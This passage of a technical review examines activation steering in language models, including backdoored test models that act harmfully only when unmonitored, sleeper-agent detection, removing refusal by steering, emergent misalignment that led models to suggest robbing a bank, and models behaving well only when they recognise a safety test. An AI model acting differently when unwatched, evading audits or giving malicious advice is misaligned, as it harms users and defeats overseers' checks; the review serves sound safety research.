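In Gemma 2 9B, $p$ averaged 2.42 for difference-in-means directions, so an even mixture needs a push about 6 per cent larger. The average was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 in the most demanding comparison, which used averaged differences between unrelated texts. These are built like a difference in means but don't represent a concept. In five other models, $p$ was also above 2 for difference-in-means directions. Later layers therefore seem to respond differently to these directions than to others, which counts against the idea that steering directions are arbitrary means of changing the output.

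The evidence is weaker for vectors found by Mack and Turner's method. These vectors averaged 2.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.01 to 2.42, which only just excludes no effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that a direction can produce sensible-looking steering without being one of the model's own features. In preliminary work, they searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

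### Vectors trained on one example

A vector trained on a single example could just encode the desired reply to that example and fail to transfer to other inputs. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take images as input, a vector trained on one carefully chosen example reduced made-up content on new inputs as well when it was added to the tokens that represent the image.

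*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that a vector trained on one scenario could change a model's behaviour in others. The model came from Poser, a collection of test models that choose between two actions in fictional scenarios. It had been deliberately made to choose the harmful action only when the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector was trained on one monitored scenario in which the model chose the harmless action. Adding this vector switched the model to the harmful action in 93 per cent of monitored scenarios, and subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action in 83 per cent of unmonitored ones.

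The Poser model had been trained to behave this way, so the vector may well have brought the behaviour out. But a preference for the harmful option is simple enough that a vector could perhaps give it to a model that never had it. Half of Poser's 24 models always choose the harmless action. Training vectors on those models too would have shown whether the planted behaviour made any difference, but the experiment used only one model, which had the behaviour.

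A second experiment tested how Gemma 2 2B recovers from a false statement. If its reply begins by saying that Einstein is best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then say that he was a physicist. Steering with vectors trained on one example removed "Just kidding!", but the model still switched, without any warning, to the truth.

The researchers measured how well the base model predicted these abrupt switches. It predicted a reply that suddenly turned truthful far better than one that kept to the false story. They conclude that the base model could already recover from false statements, and that fine-tuning may have added only the joke. However, they had first shown the base model a series of truthful replies, which would make any return to the truth more predictable. The experiment is only indirect evidence that the ability existed before fine-tuning.

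### What later layers do with a push

Later layers may begin to undo steering almost immediately. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the residual stream. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

The correction occurs only along certain directions. For a small push $\Delta$ along one of them, the next layer adds approximately $\lambda\Delta$, so the total becomes about $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. Where layers corrected each other, $\lambda$ was often near −1 or near 0.5 for the directions in which the previous layer had written most. A push of 2 would disappear if $\lambda$ were −1 and grow to 3 if it were 0.5.

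Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that steering needs unusually large strengths because it has to overcome this correction. If so, the direction that Shih and colleagues steered along may have been natural, even if the huge strength they needed was not.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of steering along a refusal direction through three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared steered and unsteered runs, and measured how much each connection between components contributed to the change in the model's choice of words. About a tenth of the connections after the steered layer reproduced 85 per cent of the steering effect. Random sets of twice as many connections reproduced less than 10 per cent.

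Within attention, steering worked mostly by changing the values, which determine what a head takes from earlier tokens, and much less by changing the scores, which determine which tokens it draws on. Holding all the scores at their unsteered levels weakened steering by only 9 per cent on average, while holding the values there weakened it by 64 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues traced the connections through which three kinds of steering vector act in two of the models. One kind was built by difference in means and two were trained by gradient descent. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. The researchers could also set 85 to 96 per cent of a vector's entries to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect.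 In Llama 3.2 3B, that leaves about 120 of 3,072 entries.

So vectors that look quite different can work through the same connections, and they need to carry very little information. This suggests that steering brings out something the network already has. The evidence would be stronger if Cheng and colleagues had also traced a vector for something other than refusal, since some of the shared connections could be a general route from the steered layer to the output. Their comparison of steered and unsteered runs also doesn't show whether a model uses the same connections when it refuses a dangerous request without steering.

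### Basins for refusing and complying

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a more general account of what happens when an activation is pushed. They took activations from ordinary text, turned them gradually in various directions and recorded where the next few layers sent them. Around each natural activation they found a basin, a region in which the layers spread neighbouring points apart less than they do outside it. Between two natural activations there was usually a barrier, where the layers pulled points apart. A slightly disturbed activation therefore tends to end up close to where it would have gone undisturbed, while one pushed across a barrier ends up somewhere else.

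Many tokens had two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's activations lay in one basin when it explained why the sky is blue and in the other when it refused a harmful request. The researchers pushed only the first token of a harmless answer into the refusal basin. The model then refused, and the activations for the following tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering.

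This looks much more like bringing out a behaviour than creating one. The push lasted for one token, and the network then moved on its own into the region it uses for ordinary refusals. The evidence for refusal is a few illustrative replies from one model, but the researchers tested the idea on a larger scale by steering from English to Chinese. On unfamiliar text, the best fixed strength produced 74.8 per cent Chinese tokens, and choosing the strength for each token to land in a basin raised this to 77.9 per cent.

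When the model was refusing the harmful request, a second, shallow basin appeared in the direction of compliance. Any useful assistant needs a state in which it answers questions, and the basin shows that the model could move into that state. It does not show that safety training had left a separate habit of answering *harmful* questions intact.

Basins also give sceptics a reason not to rely on fluent text as evidence that a push followed a natural route. Finlayson and colleagues made artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as natural ones. These behaved differently at first, for instance by shrinking in layers where natural activations grow, but behaved more like natural ones as they passed through the network. A push that produces unnatural activations could therefore still lead to fluent, ordinary-looking text.

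### Controls that would tell the readings apart

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of equal length shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Mack and Turner and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made this comparison, and Ilharco and colleagues made the equivalent one for weights. In each case the chosen direction behaved differently from the random ones. Cheng and colleagues instead used random connections and randomly deleted entries, which test the tracing but not the vector. A vector that created a behaviour rather than bringing it out would also behave differently from random ones, so this comparison shows only that the direction matters.

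A more revealing test is to run **the same method on a model never trained on the behaviour**. If steering produces the behaviour there just as easily, it is probably creating it. The earlier study of backtracking came close to this test. Its vectors did not make the base model backtrack, so steering alone was not enough. Neither Mack and Turner's work on planted behaviours nor the Poser experiment included this comparison. It is hard to make for harmful answers, because almost any base model was trained on at least some of the relevant material.

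Keeping steering strengths within the natural range of activations guards against setting off dormant pathways. The pushes that worked for Shih and colleagues fell outside that range. Cheng and colleagues added their difference-in-means vector at its original length, so the push equalled the average gap between harmful and harmless requests, although they applied it at every token. Mack and Turner chose the length of their vector by looking for fluent but altered text, which tests the output rather than the activations.

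The most direct check is to compare the steered model's activations with those seen when the behaviour arises without steering. Finlayson and colleagues did this for refusal and showed that steered replies settled in the same basin as ordinary ones. To address the dispute about safety training, a researcher would instead steer a chat model into answering requests that it normally refuses, then compare its activations with those of an earlier version that answered them before safety training. A close match at natural steering strengths would be good evidence that the steered model was using the mechanism it had before safety training. If the answers matched but the activations did not, the model would probably be producing them through a new mechanism.

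## What a failure to steer shows

Successful steering is some evidence that a model retained a behaviour, but failed steering is weak evidence that training removed it, because steering often fails on things a model plainly knows. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, built a vector from 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London", and added it to the activations of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 13, halfway through the network, where researchers often steer by default, the vector changed nothing. At layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Someone who had tried only layer 13 might have concluded that no direction in Gemma could change its answer from London to Paris.

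A researcher can show that steering produces a behaviour by finding one combination of vector, layer and strength that works, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every combination. Even with the right vector and layer, a test at the wrong strength can miss the behaviour. Hewitt's trained vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, so testing only one of those strengths would have missed three of the tasks.

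Nobody can try everything, so a failed search can only make it less likely that the behaviour is there. How much less likely depends on how often the method works on behaviours that *are* there. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a behaviour was retained or removed, and compares two imaginary methods:

| | Reliable method | Unreliable method |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the behaviour if the model retained it | 90% | 20% |
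| Produces the behaviour if training removed it | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that it was retained, after a success | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that it was retained, after a failure | 10% | 46% |

Success and failure are equally informative with the reliable method. With the unreliable one, a success raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent, while a failure lowers it only to 46 per cent. This asymmetry comes from the method's low success rate and would shrink if steering worked more consistently.

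### Effects that vary and reverse

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering was much less consistent than its average effects suggested. According to Braun's summary, they applied contrastive activation addition to the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B and tested them on multiple-choice questions about many behaviours. The effect varied widely between questions, and the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on a substantial share of them. This was partly because the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes", even though the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other.

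Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around the questions and found that vectors carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. This is awkward for anyone using steering to look for suppressed behaviour, which by definition the model doesn't show without steering.

Braun looked for the cause in the activations of Llama 2 7B, using 36 of the same question sets. For each question, he took the model's score for the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. A question is *anti-steerable* if steering lowers this difference, for instance from 1.2 to 0.7. A vector can raise the average difference and still lower it on many questions.

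He then measured how well the examples used to build a vector agree with one another. Each pair of examples has its own difference, $d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)$, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is their average cosine similarity with $v$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Two sets of four differences show what this measures. All eight vectors have the same length, about 3.16:

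| | Differences | Mean | Cosine with the mean | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 for all four | 0.95 |
| Scattered | (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 3), (−1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.95, 0.95, −0.32, −0.32 | 0.32 |

The aligned differences have a long mean that points the right way for every pair. The scattered differences mostly cancel, so their mean is a third as long and points slightly the wrong way for two of the four pairs. If these four pairs are typical, steering with that mean could have the opposite of the intended effect on half of new inputs.

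Braun found that steering was more reliable when directional agreement was higher and when the two groups of activations were better separated along the vector. Seven differently worded types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

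Low agreement doesn't mean that the behaviour is absent. The activations within each pair differ as much in the scattered set as in the aligned set, and only averaging the differences loses the information. Pure noise could look just as scattered, though. When agreement is low, researchers should therefore expect steering to fail whether or not the model retained the behaviour, so the failure is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

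### Concepts that don't line up with the output

Billa tried to predict failures with a measure that needs no training. It applies a model's final step to the activations at an earlier layer and counts the share of prompts for which the correct next word already ranks first. The reasoning is that the final step is roughly linear, so adding a vector to an activation adds the vector's own token scores to the result. If those scores favour the target word, steering should make that word more likely.

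Billa tested this on 24 families of prompts in five models, with two possible answers per family. The measure at its best layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of that correlation comes from families where both the measure and the effect were close to zero. Among families where the measure exceeded 0.1, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in three models but was only about 0.5 in the other two.

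Here are some of the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Possible answers | Correct word ranked first, at the best layer | Largest gain in the target word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 41% | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 38% | 0.167 |
| hot / cold | 11% | 0.024 |
| even / odd | 27% | 0.006 |
| dangerous / safe | 0% | 0.001 |

For continents, the gain reached 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering for parity (whether a number is even or odd) had little effect in Gemma, despite a moderate score of 27 per cent on the measure. The parity vector was about an eighth as long as the one for continents, and when the final step was applied to it, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above "odd". The score may also be misleading, because with equal numbers of even and odd prompts, a model that ranked "even" first on just over half of them, regardless of the number, would score the same.

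In Gemma, steering raised the target's probability by more than 0.1 in only 5 of the 24 families. That is close to the 20 per cent success rate of the unreliable method above. The families are everyday distinctions, and steering had no measurable effect on hot versus cold or loud versus quiet. That isn't enough to conclude that Gemma can't tell them apart, since other prompts or other ways of building the vector might have worked better.

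Some concepts seem to be present in a layer without being steerable there. Given "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," and similar sequences, a small network trained on Gemma's activations could recover the next item 91 per cent of the time at layer 5. The model's own final step recovered almost nothing until around layer 19. Steering at layer 13 had no effect, while steering at layer 24 clearly worked. Billa divides such cases into three kinds:

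- **The trained network can't recover the answer.** The concept isn't yet represented at that layer, and Billa expects every method of steering to fail.
- **The trained network can recover it, but the final step can't.** The concept is present in a non-linear form, so difference in means fails, though another method might work.
- **The final step can recover it.** Difference in means should work.

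The second description probably goes too far. Billa also reports that a simple linear probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, which suggests that the information may be linear but not aligned with the output. Even that accuracy is hard to interpret. In the geography prompts, the target answer was "Spanish" for 56 of 564, so a probe for that answer could score 90 per cent by always choosing "not Spanish". A trained network might also compute "Thursday" from an activation that records only "Wednesday", in which case layer 5 would contain the question but not the answer.

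The measure is also designed for choosing a single next word, whereas refusal unfolds over a whole reply. Many of the refusal experiments steered successfully in the middle of the network, where later layers still process the result. Billa's own test on refusal was small, with 80 prompts and a model of 1 billion parameters, but it showed how much the layer matters. Subtracting the refusal vector at the first layer left the example replies unchanged, while subtracting the corresponding vector at layer 13 of 16 ended the refusals.

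### Why similar inputs respond differently

Even a well-chosen vector and layer may not work on every input. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that this happens because concepts overlap. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and pushing along one also pushes along others.

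Each text has an ideal change in activation, which runs from its current activation to that of a fluent version expressing the target concept. Gao and colleagues treat this change as the axis of a cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many texts never quite follows the axis for a particular text, so part of the vector is perpendicular to it. They summarise this part in a plane perpendicular to the axis. The perpendicular part can help the concept appear, delay it or suppress it, depending on which sector of the plane it falls in.

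The axis alone doesn't show which sectors help. Suppose a two-dimensional space has three concepts, with formality along (1, 0), brevity along (0, 1) and legal language along (0.6, 0.8). If two activations differ by (3, 4), the difference could be 3 units of formality and 4 of brevity, or 5 units of legal language. A sideways push might help in one case and interfere in the other, and someone who sees only (3, 4) can't tell which case applies.

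The researchers tested the idea on 100 concepts in two chat models. When they shrank the sideways part of the vectors, the target concept needed a stronger push to appear, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of texts to see whether those with similar axes needed similar steering strengths, and found almost no correlation (−0.034). They conclude that one can measure how steerable a concept is on average and still be unable to predict what will happen to a particular text.

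The experiments support the unpredictability better than they support the cylinder. The researchers mapped the cylinder around a text using the three main directions of variation in a set of trained vectors, but almost any set of vectors has three such directions. The evidence for unpredictability has limits too. The missing correlation could come from noise in judging when a concept first appears, and the proof shows only that the axis and the steering vector aren't enough to predict the outcome, so some other measurement might still predict it. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separation between the two groups of activations did not consistently predict steering, contrary to what Braun found.

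If a steering vector can bring out a behaviour on some prompts and suppress it on others, an average effect of zero is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

### Steering against planted backdoors

When steering fails to produce a behaviour, researchers usually can't tell whether the model lacks the behaviour or the steering failed to elicit it. To be sure the behaviour is there, they can plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a hidden cue called the trigger.

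In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were worried about altered models that anyone can download. More than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have names indicating that their refusal direction was removed by someone, who could also have added a backdoor.

The researchers first used a general-purpose direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored behaviour, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger. Some of the damage from steering appeared only in written answers, so multiple-choice tests could miss it.

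Anthropic had found that activations across many middle layers of its own backdoored models clearly showed whether a prompt would trigger the planted behaviour. If the same is true of the 16 models, the general-purpose direction failed even though their activations contained the relevant information. However, the result concerns switching off a known behaviour, and an auditor would more often be trying to bring out an unknown one.

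Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one auditors face, in which the auditor knows the planted action but not its trigger. The trigger could be a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. The researchers trained steering vectors to produce the action without using any prompts that contained the trigger, then compared the vectors with sparse autoencoder features to identify the trigger. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes, Xing and colleagues likewise found that knowing the direction associated with a planted behaviour did not help them find the backdoor.

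Other methods can sometimes detect what steering misses. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes getting a model to leak some of its training data and searching the leaked text for possible triggers. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* compares a suspect model with a reference model that matches it on harmless text. For two Llama 2 models whose trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, the comparison could not recover the trigger, but it exposed the tampering because the suspect and reference models differed most on harmful requests. In the benchmark from *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could also flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

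### Certifying that a behaviour is gone

Failing to steer a model into some behaviour is not enough to certify that the model is free of it. A developer might want to use steering this way, for example after unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge. Some check is needed, since Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

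Trying more vectors helps, but perhaps less than an auditor would hope. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, only one of 100 trained vectors brought out the planted love of cheese in the chat model. If each new vector has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, an auditor who trains another 100 still has a 37 per cent chance of missing the behaviour.

A failed search would count for more if the developer first showed that the method works on models known to have the behaviour. To be 95 per cent confident that the method detects the behaviour at least 95 per cent of the time, the developer would have to test it on 59 such models and succeed on every one. A method with a detection rate of exactly 95 per cent would pass all 59 tests about 5 per cent of the time. The developer would also need to fix the layers, strengths and prompts in advance and use the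 same ones on the model being certified.

Those 59 models would almost certainly have planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to find. Anthropic suspects that the signal in its backdoored models was clear partly because of how it inserted the backdoors, and it doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would also have a clear signal.

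## Whether the same holds for traits such as sycophancy and malice

Most refusals open with a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", so the refusal direction may partly be a direction for those words. Sycophancy has no stock phrase. A sycophantic model might praise a weak essay in one conversation and abandon a correct sum in another, using almost entirely different words. If one direction controls both behaviours, it is less likely to be just a preference for certain words.

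### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automated method for finding directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Much as Perin and colleagues later did for their weight edits, it takes the difference in means between replies that show the trait and replies that avoid it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used five wordings of an instruction and 20 questions to get 100 replies, and had a second model score each reply for the trait and for coherence.

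Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also used the vectors for these traits to track how fine-tuning changes a model. When fine-tuning moved a model's activations further along a trait's vector, the model tended to show more of that trait afterwards. Developers can therefore watch for unwanted changes during training, or check the training examples against the vectors beforehand and remove those likely to strengthen an unwanted trait.

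*Persona Vectors* proposed preventative steering, which pushes a model *towards* a bad trait while it trains on data that would teach the trait. Suppose a model fits some sycophantic examples best when its activations lie 4 units further along the sycophancy vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply those 4 units. If the researcher adds 3 units throughout training, the weights have to supply only 1, so the model keeps 1 unit of sycophancy instead of 4 when she stops adding the vector.

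Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three chat models. Without steering, fine-tuning on bad examples raised the trait scores from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100 per cent. These are the scores after training with the strongest push they tried:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% |
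| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% |

The models stayed coherent and their general knowledge changed little, but in most cases they still learned much of the trait. Steering against hallucination also changed how the models handled harmful requests, far more than it changed hallucination. Each figure comes from a single training run with the vector applied at one layer, so another layer or stronger steering might have blocked more of the trait. Training may also have taught the models the trait along directions that the vector doesn't cover.

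Steering along more than one direction can reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered a Gemma and a Qwen model with vectors for critical roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were built without any examples of sycophancy. The selected role vectors achieved 68 per cent of a purpose-built vector's reduction in sycophancy on Gemma and 98 per cent on Qwen, despite having low cosine similarity with it. The paper cautions that different directions may still act through the same mechanism. This could happen if the vectors differ mainly in components that the model ignores.

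### Portraying a trait and being disposed to it

Researchers usually extract a persona vector for evil from a well-behaved model that they have instructed to be evil, so the vector captures how the model *portrays* an evil character. This portrayal doesn't show that the model is *disposed* to evil, which would mean that it acts that way without being asked, in situations where the trait would matter.

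A model's ability to portray malice is mostly harmless. It needs some representation of malice to continue a crime novel or explain why a message is manipulative, and developers don't want to train that away. If steering with a malice vector makes the assistant advise someone to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, the model can portray malice in the assistant's own voice. This is weak evidence that the model had any inclination to give that advice before steering. A disposition is simple enough to fit in a vector, so the steering may have added it.

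Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B from different points in its pre-training to find how early the ability to portray these traits appears. Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds the wallet. Persona vectors began to work within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, although a vector for humour barely worked even at the end. The early vectors also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training.

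The researchers conclude that pre-training sets the persona and later training only changes how strongly the model expresses it. Most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy came when developers trained the model on preferences between answers rather than on example answers.

This is good evidence that the model kept the ability to portray these traits through later training. A direction taken from stories about Alex, before the model had any assistant character, can make the assistant talk like Alex. But the finished model doesn't talk that way without steering. The experiment can't show whether later training removed a disposition toward these traits, and it isn't clear that there was one to remove, since a base model has no settled character of its own.

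### Emergent misalignment

A model can acquire a malicious disposition from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training on flawed data is known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples per subject. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The researchers scored each model on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted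 something illegal or unethical.

The researchers tested whether the flawed data had disabled a control that safety training had placed over existing malice. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, which should have shown general malice from the start if this explanation were right. Before fine-tuning, it showed no general malice. Its misalignment score was 7 per cent, mostly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it about as misaligned as it had made the safety-trained version.

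So GPT-4o did not have a malicious default that safety training was suppressing. The result was somewhat different with reinforcement learning, where the researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers without showing it any. The version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training may give some protection in this case. Rewards carry much less information than 6,000 written answers but still produced misalignment, and the researchers take this as a sign that training draws on something the model already represents.

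### What the misaligned models have in common

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that separately fine-tuned misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in their activations, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). OpenAI's researchers reached a similar result by steering with features from a sparse autoencoder they had trained on some of GPT-4o's pre-training data.

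The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also gave an early warning, since its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while responses to the 44 prompts showed no misalignment until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

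A shared direction such as the toxic persona can control much of the misalignment without representing all of it. The researchers selected ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm, and different features produced different misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona led to illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the mixture produced by any single feature.

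The researchers propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those of the model's many characters who would plausibly give it, along with those characters' other habits. A model could in principle learn only to give bad advice about cars, which *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) describes as the narrow alternative. The broader change may be easier to learn because the character already exists.

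Work in 2026 has strengthened the claim that the same holds for these traits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning amplified features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Steering could also reduce the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models almost to its original level. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the important features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

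OpenAI's researchers chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned, so the features might describe the result of the training without helping to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* avoids this problem by extracting a small set of directions before any misaligned model exists. It then tests them against random sets with the same number of dimensions.

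*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The misbehaviour would then be partly a breakdown of that ability, and not just a switch from one intact character to another. As a test, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while keeping its questionnaire answers in various characters the same as the base model's. If the assistant still became malicious, the change would not depend on losing that ability.

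The well-behaved assistant character also seems to survive bad fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. So little training is very unlikely to have built a good character from scratch. However, on a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not fully returned to its original level after further training, and the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Health advice seems to have suppressed the broad malice without fully reversing what the model learned from the insecure code.

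There is good evidence that the model retains malicious characters, while its own disposition to malice depends on which character it uses by default. The distinction between portraying malice and being disposed to it still matters, but training on a few thousand examples can be enough to turn a portrayal into a disposition.

### A direction for the assistant character

*The Assistant Axis* looked for the default assistant character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, with 1,200 replies per role, and averaged the activations into one vector per role. In all three models, the role vectors varied most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant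 minus the average of the role vectors.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to identify as the character they were playing. When Qwen was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt asked them to play a harmful character. They usually redirected the answer to something harmless.

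There is some evidence, of the kind sceptics ask for, that activations move along this steering direction in ordinary use. In long conversations with other language models playing the users, the activations stayed near the assistant end of the direction when the subject was coding, but drifted away when a user was emotionally distressed or pressed the model about its own nature. In a separate test, models including Qwen first answered an unrelated question in some role and then received a harmful request. The further a model's first reply was from the assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models.

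Those correlations are moderate, partly because distance from the assistant doesn't determine which character the model plays instead. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

The researchers also tried to prevent the drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls too far from the assistant. If $r$ is the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the new activation is

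$$h' = h - \min(r\cdot h - \tau,\; 0)\,r.$$

With $\tau = 3$, an activation at position 1 moves to 3, while one at position 5 stays at 5. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap over 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. This cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

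*The Assistant Axis* concludes that later training moves a model to one region of the space of characters but ties it there only loosely. This supports the view that other characters remain in the network, but does not quite support the idea that a separate control sits on top of them. Much of the axis existed before the model was trained as an assistant, so training seems to have shifted the model's usual position along the axis more than it added a separate control.

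### Steering against the suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for the test, so the result may not show an auditor what the model is disposed to do otherwise. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can affect the result even if the model never mentions it.

Auditors at Anthropic have therefore tried to reduce it by steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with their 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful interpretability research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods, to explain why his team at Google DeepMind had turned to more practical work.

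If a model in such a test suspects nothing and still behaves well, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on the suspicion. Bad behaviour under steering is harder to interpret. The suspicion may have been restraining the model, or steering may have weakened its safeguards by accident, as vectors for unrelated traits sometimes do. Testing random vectors of the same length would help to separate these explanations. Whichever result occurs, the auditor needs some evidence that steering reduced the suspicion and not just the model's tendency to mention it.

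### Natural language autoencoders as a check

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that can provide such evidence. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as $\hat h$. Training reduces the average error,

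$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2,$$

so a description succeeds if it contains what the second model needs to recover the numbers. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, which kept the descriptions in ordinary English, but they still contain made-up details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records included a source that does not appear in the passage. Broad themes were more often right than specific claims, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable.

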